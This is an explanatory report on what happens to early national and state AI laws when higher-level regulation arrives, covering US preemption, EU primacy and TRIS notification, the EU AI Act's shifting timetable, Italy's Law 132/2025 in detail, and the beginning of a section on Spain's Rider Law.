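# Passing AI laws shortly before higher-level regulation arrives

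## What happens to an early law when a higher-level one arrives

More than one level of government can regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, Congress, the states and some cities all pass laws on it. In Europe, the European Union (EU) legislates for its 27 member states, which also have their own parliaments. The levels seldom legislate at the same time, and several countries, states and cities have passed AI laws while a higher-level law was still being negotiated, or after it was adopted but before all of it applied. Here, an early law is one that a lower level of government passes before a higher-level law on the same matter exists or fully applies. A higher-level law binds the lower level, as a federal statute binds Texas or an EU act binds Spain.

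A legislature that expects a wider law within a few years can act now or wait. The main argument for waiting is cost. Firms that sell across borders may have to comply with the local rule first and the wider rule soon after, or with both at once under different definitions, and the government may spend years in court defending a short-lived rule. The arguments for acting now are that people already encounter the technology, the wider law may come late or never, and somebody has to try a rule before anyone knows whether it works.

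Most of the arguments about whether higher-level law should displace early laws predate AI. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, reports that supporters of broad federal displacement of state law cite the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents cite policy experiments, the closer accountability of state and local government, and the way state common law fills gaps that regulators did not foresee. The primer also quotes the scholar Roderick Hills, who argues that state regulation "makes Congress a more honest and democratically accountable regulator". If Hills is right, an early law can be useful even if it does not last, because it pushes the higher level to take a position.

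The risk to an early law depends on general rules about conflicts between levels of government. Those rules differ a good deal between the two systems.

### Preemption in the United States

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption occurs when a higher-level law displaces a lower-level one, and the Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone" in deciding whether this has happened. Congress may state that purpose in the text of the law (express preemption), or a court may infer it (implied preemption), either because federal law fills the whole field or because the state rule conflicts with it.

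In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. For example, if Congress passed a law on automated hiring tools that barred states from enforcing any requirement on them, a state law requiring audits of those tools would no longer be enforceable, even if an employer could easily comply with both. Lawsuits then depend on the clause's wording, and Adkins and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court has given certain stock phrases specific meanings that carry over from one statute to another. Congress can also add a savings clause, which protects some categories of state law. Together, the two clauses determine whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further.

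Field preemption does not require a clause in the federal statute that expressly overrides state law. A court infers it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress left no room for state rules. The Supreme Court has found such fields in nuclear safety, alien registration and locomotive equipment. If a federal agency licensed every frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models), approved each training run and inspected the developers, a state's own licensing requirement for the same models would probably be preempted, even if no federal text mentioned the states.

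Conflict preemption comes in two forms. Impossibility preemption applies when a firm cannot obey both laws, for example, when a federal rule orders AI developers to keep certain security test results secret and a state rule orders them to publish the same results. The Court has read "impossible" broadly, so a firm may rely on this form even where it could have asked the federal government for permission to comply with the state law, or could have stopped selling the product. Obstacle preemption applies when a firm could obey both laws, but the state rule gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. If Congress deliberately let hospitals choose among several ways of checking diagnostic AI, a state law prescribing one of them could be challenged on this ground.

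A state legislature cannot tell from the preemption clause alone whether a federal law will displace its own. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced state common-law claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. Under the presumption against preemption, however, courts should not read a federal law as overriding the states' historic police powers, their general power to govern for health, safety and welfare, unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Many early AI laws deal with safety or consumer protection, so the presumption ought to help them. But the Court has applied it in some cases and ignored it in others, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply where Congress has written an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since followed that suggestion,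 while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated.

All of these routes require a federal rule with the force of law, and an executive order does not supply one. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, was directed against state AI laws but did not preempt them, although some headlines suggested it had. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing legislation, but the President generally cannot do so alone, and the order did not purport to. A President can use an order to announce policy and instruct federal agencies. *AI Executive Order Presentation* (Sehgal, 2026), a set of slides that the Vermont legislature published, makes the same distinction and adds that a federal regulation can preempt a state law. An agency needs authority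 from Congress to issue such a regulation.

### Primacy and harmonisation in the European Union

The European counterpart is primacy. Since *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that EU law prevails over national law that conflicts with it, and national courts must set the conflicting rule aside. This applies whichever law came first, so a national AI law gets no priority for being earlier.

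How much room an EU act leaves for national law depends on its form and on how fully it harmonises the subject. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must write into its own law by a deadline. Under full harmonisation, states may neither loosen nor tighten the EU rule; under minimum harmonisation, they may exceed it. For example, if an EU act required chatbots to identify themselves as machines at the start of a conversation, a member state could also require an hourly reminder under minimum harmonisation but not under full harmonisation. The form of the act does not determine the degree of harmonisation, and a single act may harmonise one matter fully and leave another partly open.

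These rules govern conflicts between two laws in force. In the years between an EU act's adoption and the deadline for complying with it, member states are already bound by the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. They must help the Union achieve its tasks and refrain from measures that could jeopardise its objectives. The leading case on what this duty requires before a deadline is the Court of Justice's *Inter-Environnement Wallonie ASBL v Région Wallonne* (1997), which concerned toxic waste.

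In April 1992 the government of Wallonia, a Belgian region, issued an order requiring a permit for installations that handled dangerous waste, except those that formed an integral part of an industrial production process. An EU directive on waste, which Belgium had to carry out by 1 April 1993, allowed exemptions only on narrower conditions. An environmental association asked Belgium's Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, to annul the order. The Belgian judges agreed that the exemption contradicted the directive, but Wallonia had acted almost a year before the deadline, so they asked the Court of Justice whether the contradiction mattered. According to the press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/96* (1997), that question had never come before the Court.

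The Commission, the EU's executive, argued that a state may not adopt a contrary provision at any time after the directive. Belgium, France and the United Kingdom argued that states remain free to do so until the deadline, though the British government accepted that a state must not make correct compliance impossible or excessively difficult. The Court of Justice's ruling was closer to the British qualification than to the Commission's position. It held that states need not comply before the deadline, but must meanwhile refrain from measures "liable seriously to compromise the result prescribed".

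The Court left it to national judges to apply this, but told them to consider whether the national rules purport to carry out the directive in full, what practical effects the incompatible rules have, and how long they will last. If the legislature presents an incompatible law as complete and final and could not amend it in time, the law is presumed to compromise the result the directive requires. Transitional measures, and measures that carry out a directive in stages, do not necessarily compromise that result, even if they are temporarily incompatible with the directive. A provisional law that the legislature can change quickly therefore runs much less risk than one meant to be permanent.

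The 1997 judgment does not restrain a state while the wider law is still a proposal, because a directive takes legal effect only once the EU has adopted it and notified the states. The case also concerned a directive, whereas the EU's main AI law is a regulation whose parts start to apply on different dates. The duty of sincere cooperation covers both kinds of act, so a similar restraint is likely for regulations, but the judgment did not decide that.

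### Notifying a draft: the TRIS procedure

The EU has a separate procedure for national laws that are still drafts. *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) requires member states to send the Commission any draft "technical regulation" and wait before adopting it. Officials call this TRIS notification, after the Technical Regulation Information System. The duty covers rules on products and on information society services, which are services normally provided for pay, at a distance, electronically and at the user's individual request. A rule on services counts only if it specifically targets services of that kind. A national duty on companies that offer online chatbots would normally fall under the procedure, while a general employment law that happened to affect some software would not.

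Notification starts a standstill of three months, during which the other member states and the Commission read the draft. They may send comments, which the notifying state must take into account as far as possible. If they think the draft may obstruct the free movement of goods or services, they may issue a detailed opinion, a formal objection that lengthens the wait and obliges the state to report what it proposes to do about it. The Commission sent Italy a formal opinion on its AI bill through this channel in 2024. The longest waits apply where EU legislation on the same subject is already on its way. All the periods run from the day the Commission receives the draft:

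| What happens | Wait for rules on products | Wait for rules on online services |
|---|---|---|
| The state notifies a draft | 3 months | 3 months |
| The Commission or another state issues a detailed opinion | 6 months | 4 months |
| The Commission announces that it intends to propose an EU act on the matter | 12 months | No extra wait |
| The Commission finds that a proposal already before Parliament and the Council covers the matter | 12 months | 12 months |
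| The Council adopts its first-reading position during a 12-month wait | 18 months | 18 months |

According to the directive's preamble, the 12-month and 18-month blocks exist to keep national measures from compromising EU legislation in the same field. They are the closest thing in EU law to a legal duty to wait for higher-level legislation, but they have limits. The Commission has to invoke them within three months of notification. They lapse if it withdraws its proposal or once the EU adopts the act, though the state must then take account of the act itself. There is an urgency exception for serious and unforeseeable threats to public health or safety and, for rules on services, to public policy, especially the protection of minors. A state that makes its draft significantly stricter or wider after notifying it must notify again, which restarts the waiting period. Laws that merely comply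 with a binding EU act need no notification.

A state that skips the notification procedure may end up with a law it cannot enforce. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* cites two judgments. In *CIA Security* (1996), the Court of Justice held that national courts can declare a rule inapplicable to individuals if the state should have notified it and did not. In *Unilever* (2000), the Court extended this to rules that a state had notified but adopted before the standstill ended. So a company facing a fine or lawsuit under an AI law can defend itself by showing that the government did not follow the procedure, whatever the merits of the rule and even years after its adoption.

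### The AI Act and its moving dates

The most important higher-level law for early AI laws in Europe is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a short list of practices, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I), or if it is used in a listed area such as hiring or credit (Annex III). Lighter transparency duties apply to some other systems, such as those that generate images or text, and the Act leaves most of the rest unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots.

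The Act applies in stages, and its timetable has changed. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, and from the amending law.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance rules, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
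| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking duties for content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing products under adapted rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
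| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk duties for Annex III would have begun six days later.

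In the law's preamble, the European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that tell firms how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the Omnibus as largely cosmetic and argues that Brussels only bought itself more time. If so, another postponement is conceivable, although the preamble calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready to avoid further delays.

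The Omnibus delayed the AI Act's duties for hiring software by sixteen months, which lengthened the wait for any national parliament that decided in 2024 to leave the matter to the Act. For some systems the duties may never apply, because a high-risk system already on the market before they begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

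The Omnibus also changed the Act's requirements and definitions. The 2024 version required firms to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Firms must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", on which much of the high-risk category depends. A national law that borrowed the 2024 wording would now unintentionally require more than the Act does. This can lead to definitional lock-in, where an early law's definitions persist after later laws have adopted different ones, and firms must meet both. Early supervisors can also lose authority. The Omnibus refined and widened the exclusive powers of the Commission's AI Office over AI systems built on general-purpose models, which now cover cases where companies in the same group made the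 model and the system.

Under the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The broadest authorisation is Article 2(11), which allows states to go on "maintaining or introducing" rules that are "more favourable to workers in terms of protecting their rights" where employers use AI. This covers laws that a state passed before the Act as well as later ones. Article 2(11) also allows more favourable collective agreements. The Omnibus rewrote other paragraphs of Article 2 but left this one unchanged. The paragraph only protects workers against their employers' use of AI, so a national rule that placed design duties on companies selling hiring software would be hard to fit within it.

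Article 5(5) also leaves room for national law on police use of systems that recognise people at a distance in real time, for instance by their faces. The Act bans this use in public places with some exceptions, but each state decides whether to allow the exceptions and may "introduce, in accordance with Union law, more restrictive laws". Article 99(1) requires states to "lay down the rules on penalties and other enforcement measures". The Omnibus's new bans on sexual deepfakes do not stop prosecutors from using national criminal law, provided that nobody is punished twice for the same conduct, and victims keep their national remedies for violations of image, privacy and dignity. The Omnibus also lets states write frameworks for real-world testing of AI in certain regulated products, such as machinery, after notifying the Commission.

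A national AI law that keeps to these areas, or to matters the Act does not regulate, can remain in force after the Act arrives. A law that adds general duties for providers of AI systems is much less likely to remain in force.

### The possible fates

An early law may be absorbed, narrowed, frozen, repealed or left in place. The outcome can differ between articles of the same law, and a law can go through more than one of these outcomes.

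Absorption means that the higher-level law takes over the substance of the early one. The early rules become redundant, or the legislature rewrites them to implement the wider law locally. For example, the supervisory authority stays and enforces the EU's duties instead of national ones. Its staff and their experience may remain even though the original text is gone.

Narrowing removes the parts of the early law that conflict with the higher-level one and keeps the rest. The legislature can do this in advance by amending a draft after a detailed opinion from the European Commission, or a court can do it later by refusing to apply one article. What remains can be legally sound but work awkwardly, because its drafters designed it to work with the removed parts.

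A frozen law has been drafted or passed but temporarily has no effect. A TRIS standstill freezes a draft, and a court order can suspend a passed law during a lawsuit. A moratorium, which bans states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years, would freeze many statutes at once. Legislatures also freeze their own laws by postponing the start date, often to see what the higher level will do. Firms then have to decide whether to prepare for duties that may never begin.

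When preemption or primacy applies, courts decline to enforce the state or national rule, but it stays in the statute book, and only the legislature that passed it can repeal it. Some legislatures include a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it. Others repeal the law under pressure from industry or the higher level of government before any court has ruled on a conflict, so it remains unknown whether the law would have survived a ruling.

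An early law survives when the higher-level law sets only minimum requirements, when a savings clause or a provision like Article 2(11) protects it, or when the two laws cover different subjects. It can also survive because nobody challenges it, which leaves firms complying with a rule that may be invalid. Sometimes the higher-level law does not arrive. When the White House ordered its staff to draft a federal statute overriding state AI laws, Bullock judged it "by far the most likely outcome" that Congress would not enact it.

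## Italy's AI law and the EU AI Act

Italy narrowed its AI law before passing it. The government introduced the bill in the Senate on 20 May 2024, after EU negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act but before the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had approved it. During the sixteen months Parliament took to pass the bill, the European Commission objected to a large part of it, and the Senate deleted or rewrote most of what the Commission had criticised. Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025 as the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU.

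### The bill and the Commission's reply

The bill had 26 articles, against 113 in the AI Act. Some set principles for using AI in health care, work, the professions, public administration and the courts. Others named the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as supervisors, created new crimes, required labels on AI-generated broadcasts, and let the government write more detailed rules by decree. The government knew the case against national AI laws. In a briefing on the bill and the proposed AI Act, the Dipartimento per il programma di Governo (2024), a department of the prime minister's office, wrote that divergent national rules could have fragmented the EU's internal market and left firms less certain of the law.

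Italy notified the bill to the Commission on 2 August 2024, the day after the AI Act entered into force, under the TRIS procedure for draft technical rules (notification 2024/0438/IT). The Commission replied with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, and Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, date the opinion to 4 November 2024, while *AI Legislation*, a client note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives 5 November. The longest standstill that the opinion could trigger ended by early February 2025, and the Senate did not vote until 20 March, so Italy respected it.

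Burelli and Agrati, who both work on EU law at the University of Milan, also differ from Hogan Lovells on what the opinion covered. Relying on a parliamentary record, they report that the opinion concerned only the two provisions that counted as technical rules: the labels and a preference for Italian data centres. Burelli adds that the Commission did not contest the bill's definition of AI models, because a definition is not a technical rule. Hogan Lovells describes a much longer list of objections that includes the definition. The accounts may differ because the Commission made its other objections as comments. The Senate's amendments went well beyond the two technical rules. The table compares the longer list with the official text of the law, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

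| Subject | The bill | The Commission's request | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the AI Act | General reference to EU law | Refer to the AI Act by name | Changed: Article 1(2) requires courts and officials to read the law in line with the AI Act |
| AI models | Its own, wider definition | Use the EU definition | Changed: Article 2 refers to the AI Act |
| Data | Public buyers favour suppliers that keep "critical data" in Italy | Limit the term to national security | Partly changed: "strategic data", and the preference is optional |
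| Patients | Right to know of the AI, its benefits and its decision logic | Limit the duty to the use of AI | Changed: Article 7(3) covers only the use |
| Professions | AI permitted only for support tasks | Drop limits on AI that is not high-risk | Partly changed: softer wording, similar limit |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and legal research | Allow uses that do not harm fundamental rights | Changed: wider use, but judges take every decision |
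| Supervisors | AgID and ACN | Ensure independence | Not changed |
| Labels | The letters "IA" on AI-made broadcasts | Avoid duplicating the AI Act | Changed: article deleted |
| Penalties | Broad power for the government to regulate unlawful uses | Align with Article 99 of the AI Act | Partly changed: AI Act fines follow Article 99, but the power to write new crimes remains |

### How far the changes went

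The bill's earlier, broader definition of AI models would have given it a different scope from the AI Act, which it was supposed to accompany. The new definition removes that mismatch by referring to the AI Act, but Agrati and Burelli, two of the bill's critics, would have preferred no definition at all. They see a risk that readers of a national law that repeats or points to an EU regulation may think the duty comes from Italian law. Article 2 also refers to the AI Act's definitions for anything the Italian law does not expressly cover, and Agrati worries that people will take this to mean that EU rules apply only where Italian law has no rule. The cross-reference does have a practical advantage, because the Italian parliament had no copied wording to correct when the Digital Omnibus narrowed one of the AI Act's definitions in July 2026.

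The data-centre preference changed less than the new wording suggests. The Senate replaced "critical" data with "strategic" data without defining either term, and public buyers now "may" favour suppliers that store and process this data in Italy. According to Burelli, members of parliament had proposed extending the preference to data centres in any EU country, which would have removed most of the discrimination, but the final text still refers only to Italian territory. It is stricter than the bill in one respect, because suppliers must now have their disaster-recovery sites in Italy too to qualify. Agrati concludes that a preference based on nationality survives in a non-binding form.

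The largest change to the bill was the removal of its labelling rules. Broadcasters and streaming services would have had to mark anything that AI had made or altered, even in part, with the letters "IA" at the beginning and end. Video-sharing platforms would have had to let users declare AI content in their uploads. Article 50 of the AI Act has more general rules on the same subject. Providers must make AI output detectable as artificial, and people who publish manipulated content must disclose the manipulation. Under the Court of Justice's 1973 *Variola* judgment, member states may not re-enact EU rules that already apply directly. Agrati explains that they may adopt implementing measures, but these must not obstruct the regulation or hide its EU origin, and must stay within the discretion it leaves to states. A labelling rule stricter than Article 50 does not meet these conditions, and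 Burelli argues that an equally strict one would not either.

If the label had stayed in the Italian law and taken effect with the rest of it, viewers would have had it about ten months before Article 50 began to apply. Meanwhile, Spain's government drafted its own labelling law.

The bill would have let the government regulate the unlawful use of AI "organically", meaning as a complete subject. Burelli thought this redundant because the AI Act already regulates the subject and leaves member states only the rules on penalties. Law 132/2025 splits the power in two. Article 24(2) requires the government to give AgID and ACN the power to impose the AI Act's fines, within the Act's limits. Article 24(3) lets the government "adapt and specify" the law on making or using AI unlawfully, including by creating new crimes.

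### The clause against extra duties

Under Article 3(5), Law 132/2025 creates no obligations beyond those that the AI Act sets for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The clause was in the version that the Senate approved in March 2025, according to Senato della Repubblica documents. *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act* (Bokszczanin-Gołaś, 2026) cites the clause as Article 3(6) and the duty to read the law in line with the AI Act as Article 2(2). In the official text, these are Articles 3(5) and 1(2).

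The clause is odd because other articles of the same law clearly impose duties. A judge could read it broadly, to mean that Law 132/2025 imposes no duty that the AI Act doesn't, but then several articles would have almost no effect. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only duties concerning the systems and models themselves, such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Italy could then still regulate how doctors, lawyers and criminals use them. Hogan Lovells' *Italy's AI Law*, written when the law took effect, treats Articles 1(2) and 3(5) as the law's "interpretative compass". On this view, if an article has two plausible meanings, the one that stays within EU law prevails, and a company could cite the clause against an authority that demanded more.

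The clause covers only "this law", so the Italian parliament can still add duties in another statute, as far as EU law allows. The clause is also missing from some of the powers that parliament gave the government. Article 16, on the data and algorithms used to train AI, repeats the ban on further obligations in areas that the AI Act covers, but Article 24(3), on unlawful uses, does not.

### Health, professions, minors and deepfakes

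Article 7 gives patients a right to know that AI is in use. The Commission had asked Italy to limit the duty to this, so it apparently did not consider the narrower duty excessive. The same article leaves every medical decision to medical professionals. Bokszczanin-Gołaś points out that nothing in the AI Act prevents AI from replacing medical staff and argues that Italy has therefore gone further than the Act, to patients' detriment. For example, AI screening for diabetic eye disease could help most in places with no specialist, and emergency departments could use AI to decide whom to examine first. Her paraphrase, that AI may "support, not replace" staff, is stricter than the official wording. A clinic can use the screening tool as long as a doctor makes the decision, but it cannot offer a service with no doctor.

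This rule governs who may take a medical decision, so it fits within Article 3(5) on the narrow reading. Article 7(6) fits less easily because it requires AI systems in health care to be reliable and periodically checked and updated, whatever their risk category. This requirement probably adds nothing to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems or any others if Article 3(5) controls it.

The rule for professions such as law and accountancy is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the clause. Article 13 limits AI to supporting tasks, requires human intellectual work to predominate, and obliges professionals to tell clients clearly and completely which AI systems they use. In response to the Commission, the Senate changed the wording from AI use being "permitted" only for supporting tasks to its being "aimed" only at them. Agrati considers the new version more permissive, but it gives little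 assurance to a lawyer who wants AI to draft a whole contract. The disclosure rule is new, since the AI Act has no general duty to tell clients about an ordinary drafting assistant. It can be defended as a rule about the relationship between professional and client, but a lawyer who uses AI at work is also a deployer under the AI Act, which sets duties for deployers.

Under Article 4(4) of Italy's law, children under fourteen need a parent's consent to access AI technologies and for the related use of their personal data. Those aged fourteen to seventeen can consent to the data use themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand. Taken literally, this would require an age check on every chatbot, and on many games and search engines. Hogan Lovells criticises the drafting and argues that the article only specifies who can consent to data processing where EU data protection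 law already makes consent the legal basis. That interpretation fits the clause, but it gives parents much less control than the text appears to, because an AI service that processed a child's data on another legal basis would not need their consent.

Of the provisions in Italy's AI law, the deepfake crime fits best with the EU AI Act. Article 26 adds Article 612-*quater* to the criminal code, which sets a prison term of one to five years for causing someone unjust harm by spreading, without their consent, AI-falsified images, video or voices that could pass as genuine. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but can act without one if, for instance, the victim is incapable because of age or illness, or is a public authority targeted because of its functions. The offence creates no duty for AI providers. It took effect almost fourteen months before the EU's ban on AI that produces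 non-consensual sexual images, and that ban leaves national criminal law in place.

Bokszczanin-Gołaś worries about satire and parody, which have no express exemption. She describes the crime as covering any content capable of misleading, but the official text is narrower because the prosecution must also prove unjust harm. Her article also mentions a sentence of three to eight years for deepfakes that affect elections, which is not in the official text. Article 26 does provide two to six years for using AI to deceive people in the exercise of their political rights, and two to seven years for AI-assisted market manipulation. It also makes the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in any crime where AI was an insidious means, hindered the defence or worsened the consequences.

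The workplace rules raise fewer doubts. Employers must tell workers about AI in the cases that a 1997 decree already covers, and Article 2(11) of the AI Act would in any case allow Italy to protect workers more than the Act does.

### Supervisors without new money

Article 20 makes AgID the notifying authority, which accredits and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems. ACN is the market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point for the EU, and it can inspect and penalise. The central bank and the securities and insurance regulators remain responsible for the financial sector. The objection is that ACN works under the prime minister's office while the government is a large user of AI. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially.

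Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, raised the same objection as the Commission. According to Bokszczanin-Gołaś, it wrote to parliament and the government in March 2024 to ask for independent supervisors, and it expressed the same concern in its formal opinion on the bill, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge* (2024). An amendment proposed in the Senate would have created a dedicated authority for AI and neurotechnology, but parliament kept the two agencies. The argument for them is mostly practical, since they already had staff and technical expertise, and the AI Act's governance rules had begun to apply in August 2025, two months before the Italian law took effect. A draft of the later decree on the authorities' powers adds the Garante to the market surveillance authorities, which would partly address the objection.

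A new authority would also have needed money, and Article 27 forbids new public spending under the law. The only exception is €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI experiments at the foreign ministry. Article 23 separately authorises up to €1 billion of investment in AI, cybersecurity and related companies, using an existing venture capital fund. The Partito Democratico, the main opposition party, made the lack of resources a central complaint in its *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), published on the day the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed the bill by 136 votes to 94.

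Bokszczanin-Gołaś predicts that enforcement will be symbolic. She reports that Italy's communications and data protection regulators have repeatedly named a lack of resources as their main obstacle, and that a coordination committee at the prime minister's office has no binding power to settle disputes between supervisors. She gives no figures for ACN's budget, so her prediction is an inference from other agencies. The law allowed 90 days for a decree setting up an observatory on AI at work, whose members are unpaid, and 120 days for one on health research data, but she reports that no implementing measure had appeared six months after enactment.

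### The implementing decrees

Much of Law 132/2025 depends on decrees that parliament authorised the government to write within twelve months. On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two of them. One concerns supervision, penalties, regulatory sandboxes, training and some employment matters, and the other covers police use of AI and civil and criminal liability, according to Ferrari (2026), a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, who stressed that neither text was final. The government sent parliament the police and liability draft, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), on 24 June. The supervision draft, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), followed on 3 July. News reports described a further approval in August.

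The AI Act partly leaves police use of AI to the member states. Sky TG24's *Governo Meloni, ok del Cdm a decreti sull'IA* (2026) covered the press conference, where the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said police could use AI before a crime to counter threats such as terrorism or to find missing people and trafficking victims, if a police chief requested it and a judicial authority agreed. They could also use it after a crime, with other safeguards. Piantedosi denied that the decree would create mass surveillance. Federica Meta's *Intelligenza artificiale, il governo vara la cornice italiana* (2026) reported that the package also introduced civil liability for harm from AI and banned the use of biometric databases.

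The criminal provisions are harder to reconcile with the promise not to go beyond the AI Act. Article 24(5) of the law requires the government to create, by decree, separate offences for failing, even through negligence, to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI, if the failure puts lives, public safety or national security in concrete danger. The decree must also specify how criminal responsibility depends on a person's actual control over the system. It must help injured people in civil cases, for instance through rules on the burden of proof that take account of a system's risk category under the AI Act.

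An offence of omitting safety measures requires defined duties to take particular measures. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will impose such duties, but not before December 2027. If the Italian offence applied earlier, prosecutors would have to rely on duties in other law, perhaps general rules on negligence, or the decree would have to create them. Hogan Lovells expects courts to interpret the decrees, like the law itself, as adding no obligations beyond the AI Act. That would be safer for companies, but the offence might cover little conduct until the European duties begin.

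The timing was also awkward, because the government sent both drafts to parliament a few weeks before the Omnibus amended the AI Act, which the drafts were meant to implement. Agrati had warned a year earlier that a national law written before the EU finished its own implementing work could be born "already old".

### A needed correction or a needless surrender

Hogan Lovells regards the Commission's intervention as a correction Italy needed. The Commission had criticised almost every important part of the bill, and the firm thought withdrawing the bill was the simplest way to avoid overlap. It also read the opinion as a warning to other governments not to legislate where the EU had already built a common framework. Burelli thinks the bill would be superfluous even if it did not conflict with EU law, and that its purpose is mainly political. Agrati argues that officials will tend to apply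 the Italian text first because it is closer to hand. Unlike judges, they cannot ask the Court of Justice for guidance, and only litigation will correct their mistakes.

The government considers its AI law a success. Cabinet undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano told reporters in June 2026 that Italy was the first country with a comprehensive national AI framework and that the decrees resulted from constant dialogue with the EU.

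Bokszczanin-Gołaś thinks that Italy gave up too much. In her account, the AI Act is a minimum harmonisation law, so Italy could have adopted stronger rules, for example on AI's environmental impact. In her view, Article 3(5) of the Italian law gave up that option by making the Act's requirements a maximum as well as a minimum. She contrasts this with Poland's draft law, which has no such clause.

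The Act generally does more than set a minimum that states can exceed. The claim that it sets only a minimum conflicts with its first recital, and the special permission for worker protection in Article 2(11) would be unnecessary if states could exceed the Act everywhere. Bokszczanin-Gołaś relies on recitals 7 to 10 to support national freedom in health care, employment and public administration, but in her conclusion she describes the Act differently, as maximum harmonisation for high-risk systems with national discretion elsewhere. That description is easier to defend and close to the view of Burelli, who thinks the choice of a regulation suggests full harmonisation but accepts that the Act leaves states enough room that it is not strictly maximum.

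The disagreement is about AI that is not high-risk, for which the AI Act has few duties or none. Either the EU left this area for states to regulate, or it decided that such systems should be free of further duties. The Commission must hold the second view, since it asked Italy to drop limits on ordinary AI in the professions. Burelli supports this view. An adviser to the Court of Justice had accepted, in a case about Airbnb, that an EU regulation does not block national rules outside its scope, but Burelli argues that the AI Act applies to AI in every sector it does not expressly exclude, so Italy cannot treat health or justice as outside it. This argument is strong against national rules on how AI systems must work but weaker against Article 13, because a law can apply to a sector without settling every question in it, and the AI Act does not determine what a lawyer owes a client.

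Italy also gave up less than Bokszczanin-Gołaś suggests. The label was probably unlawful anyway, and the rules on doctors, professionals and deepfakes survived. Since Article 3(5) limits only Law 132/2025, parliament could still pass a separate statute on the energy use of data centres, one of her examples from other countries. The amendments did prevent a court test of the disputed provisions. Only the Court of Justice could say how much room the AI Act leaves for national law, and a case over the remaining Italian rules might still reach it. In July 2025, after both chambers had amended the bill, Agrati thought there was still a risk of infringement proceedings.

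## Spain's early rules on algorithms at work, AI testing and AI labels

Spain introduced its AI rules piece by piece, while Italy put most of its own into one statute. The first, a 2021 labour law, gave employees' representatives a right to information about algorithms. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the Spanish government set up an AI supervisor and a testing programme by decree. A later bill to enforce the Act included fines for unlabelled AI content, but an early election almost certainly killed it in October 2026.

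### The Rider Law

Spanish delivery apps used to treat most of their couriers as self-employed. In September 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a courier for the delivery app Glovo was an employee, and the government then negotiated a law with unions and employers' associations. Royal Decree-Law 9/2021 took effect in August 2021, and a few weeks later parliament replaced it with Law 12/2021, known as the Rider Law. The law presumes that couriers who work through platforms are employees, though a company can rebut this with evidence, as the law firm Garrigues explains.

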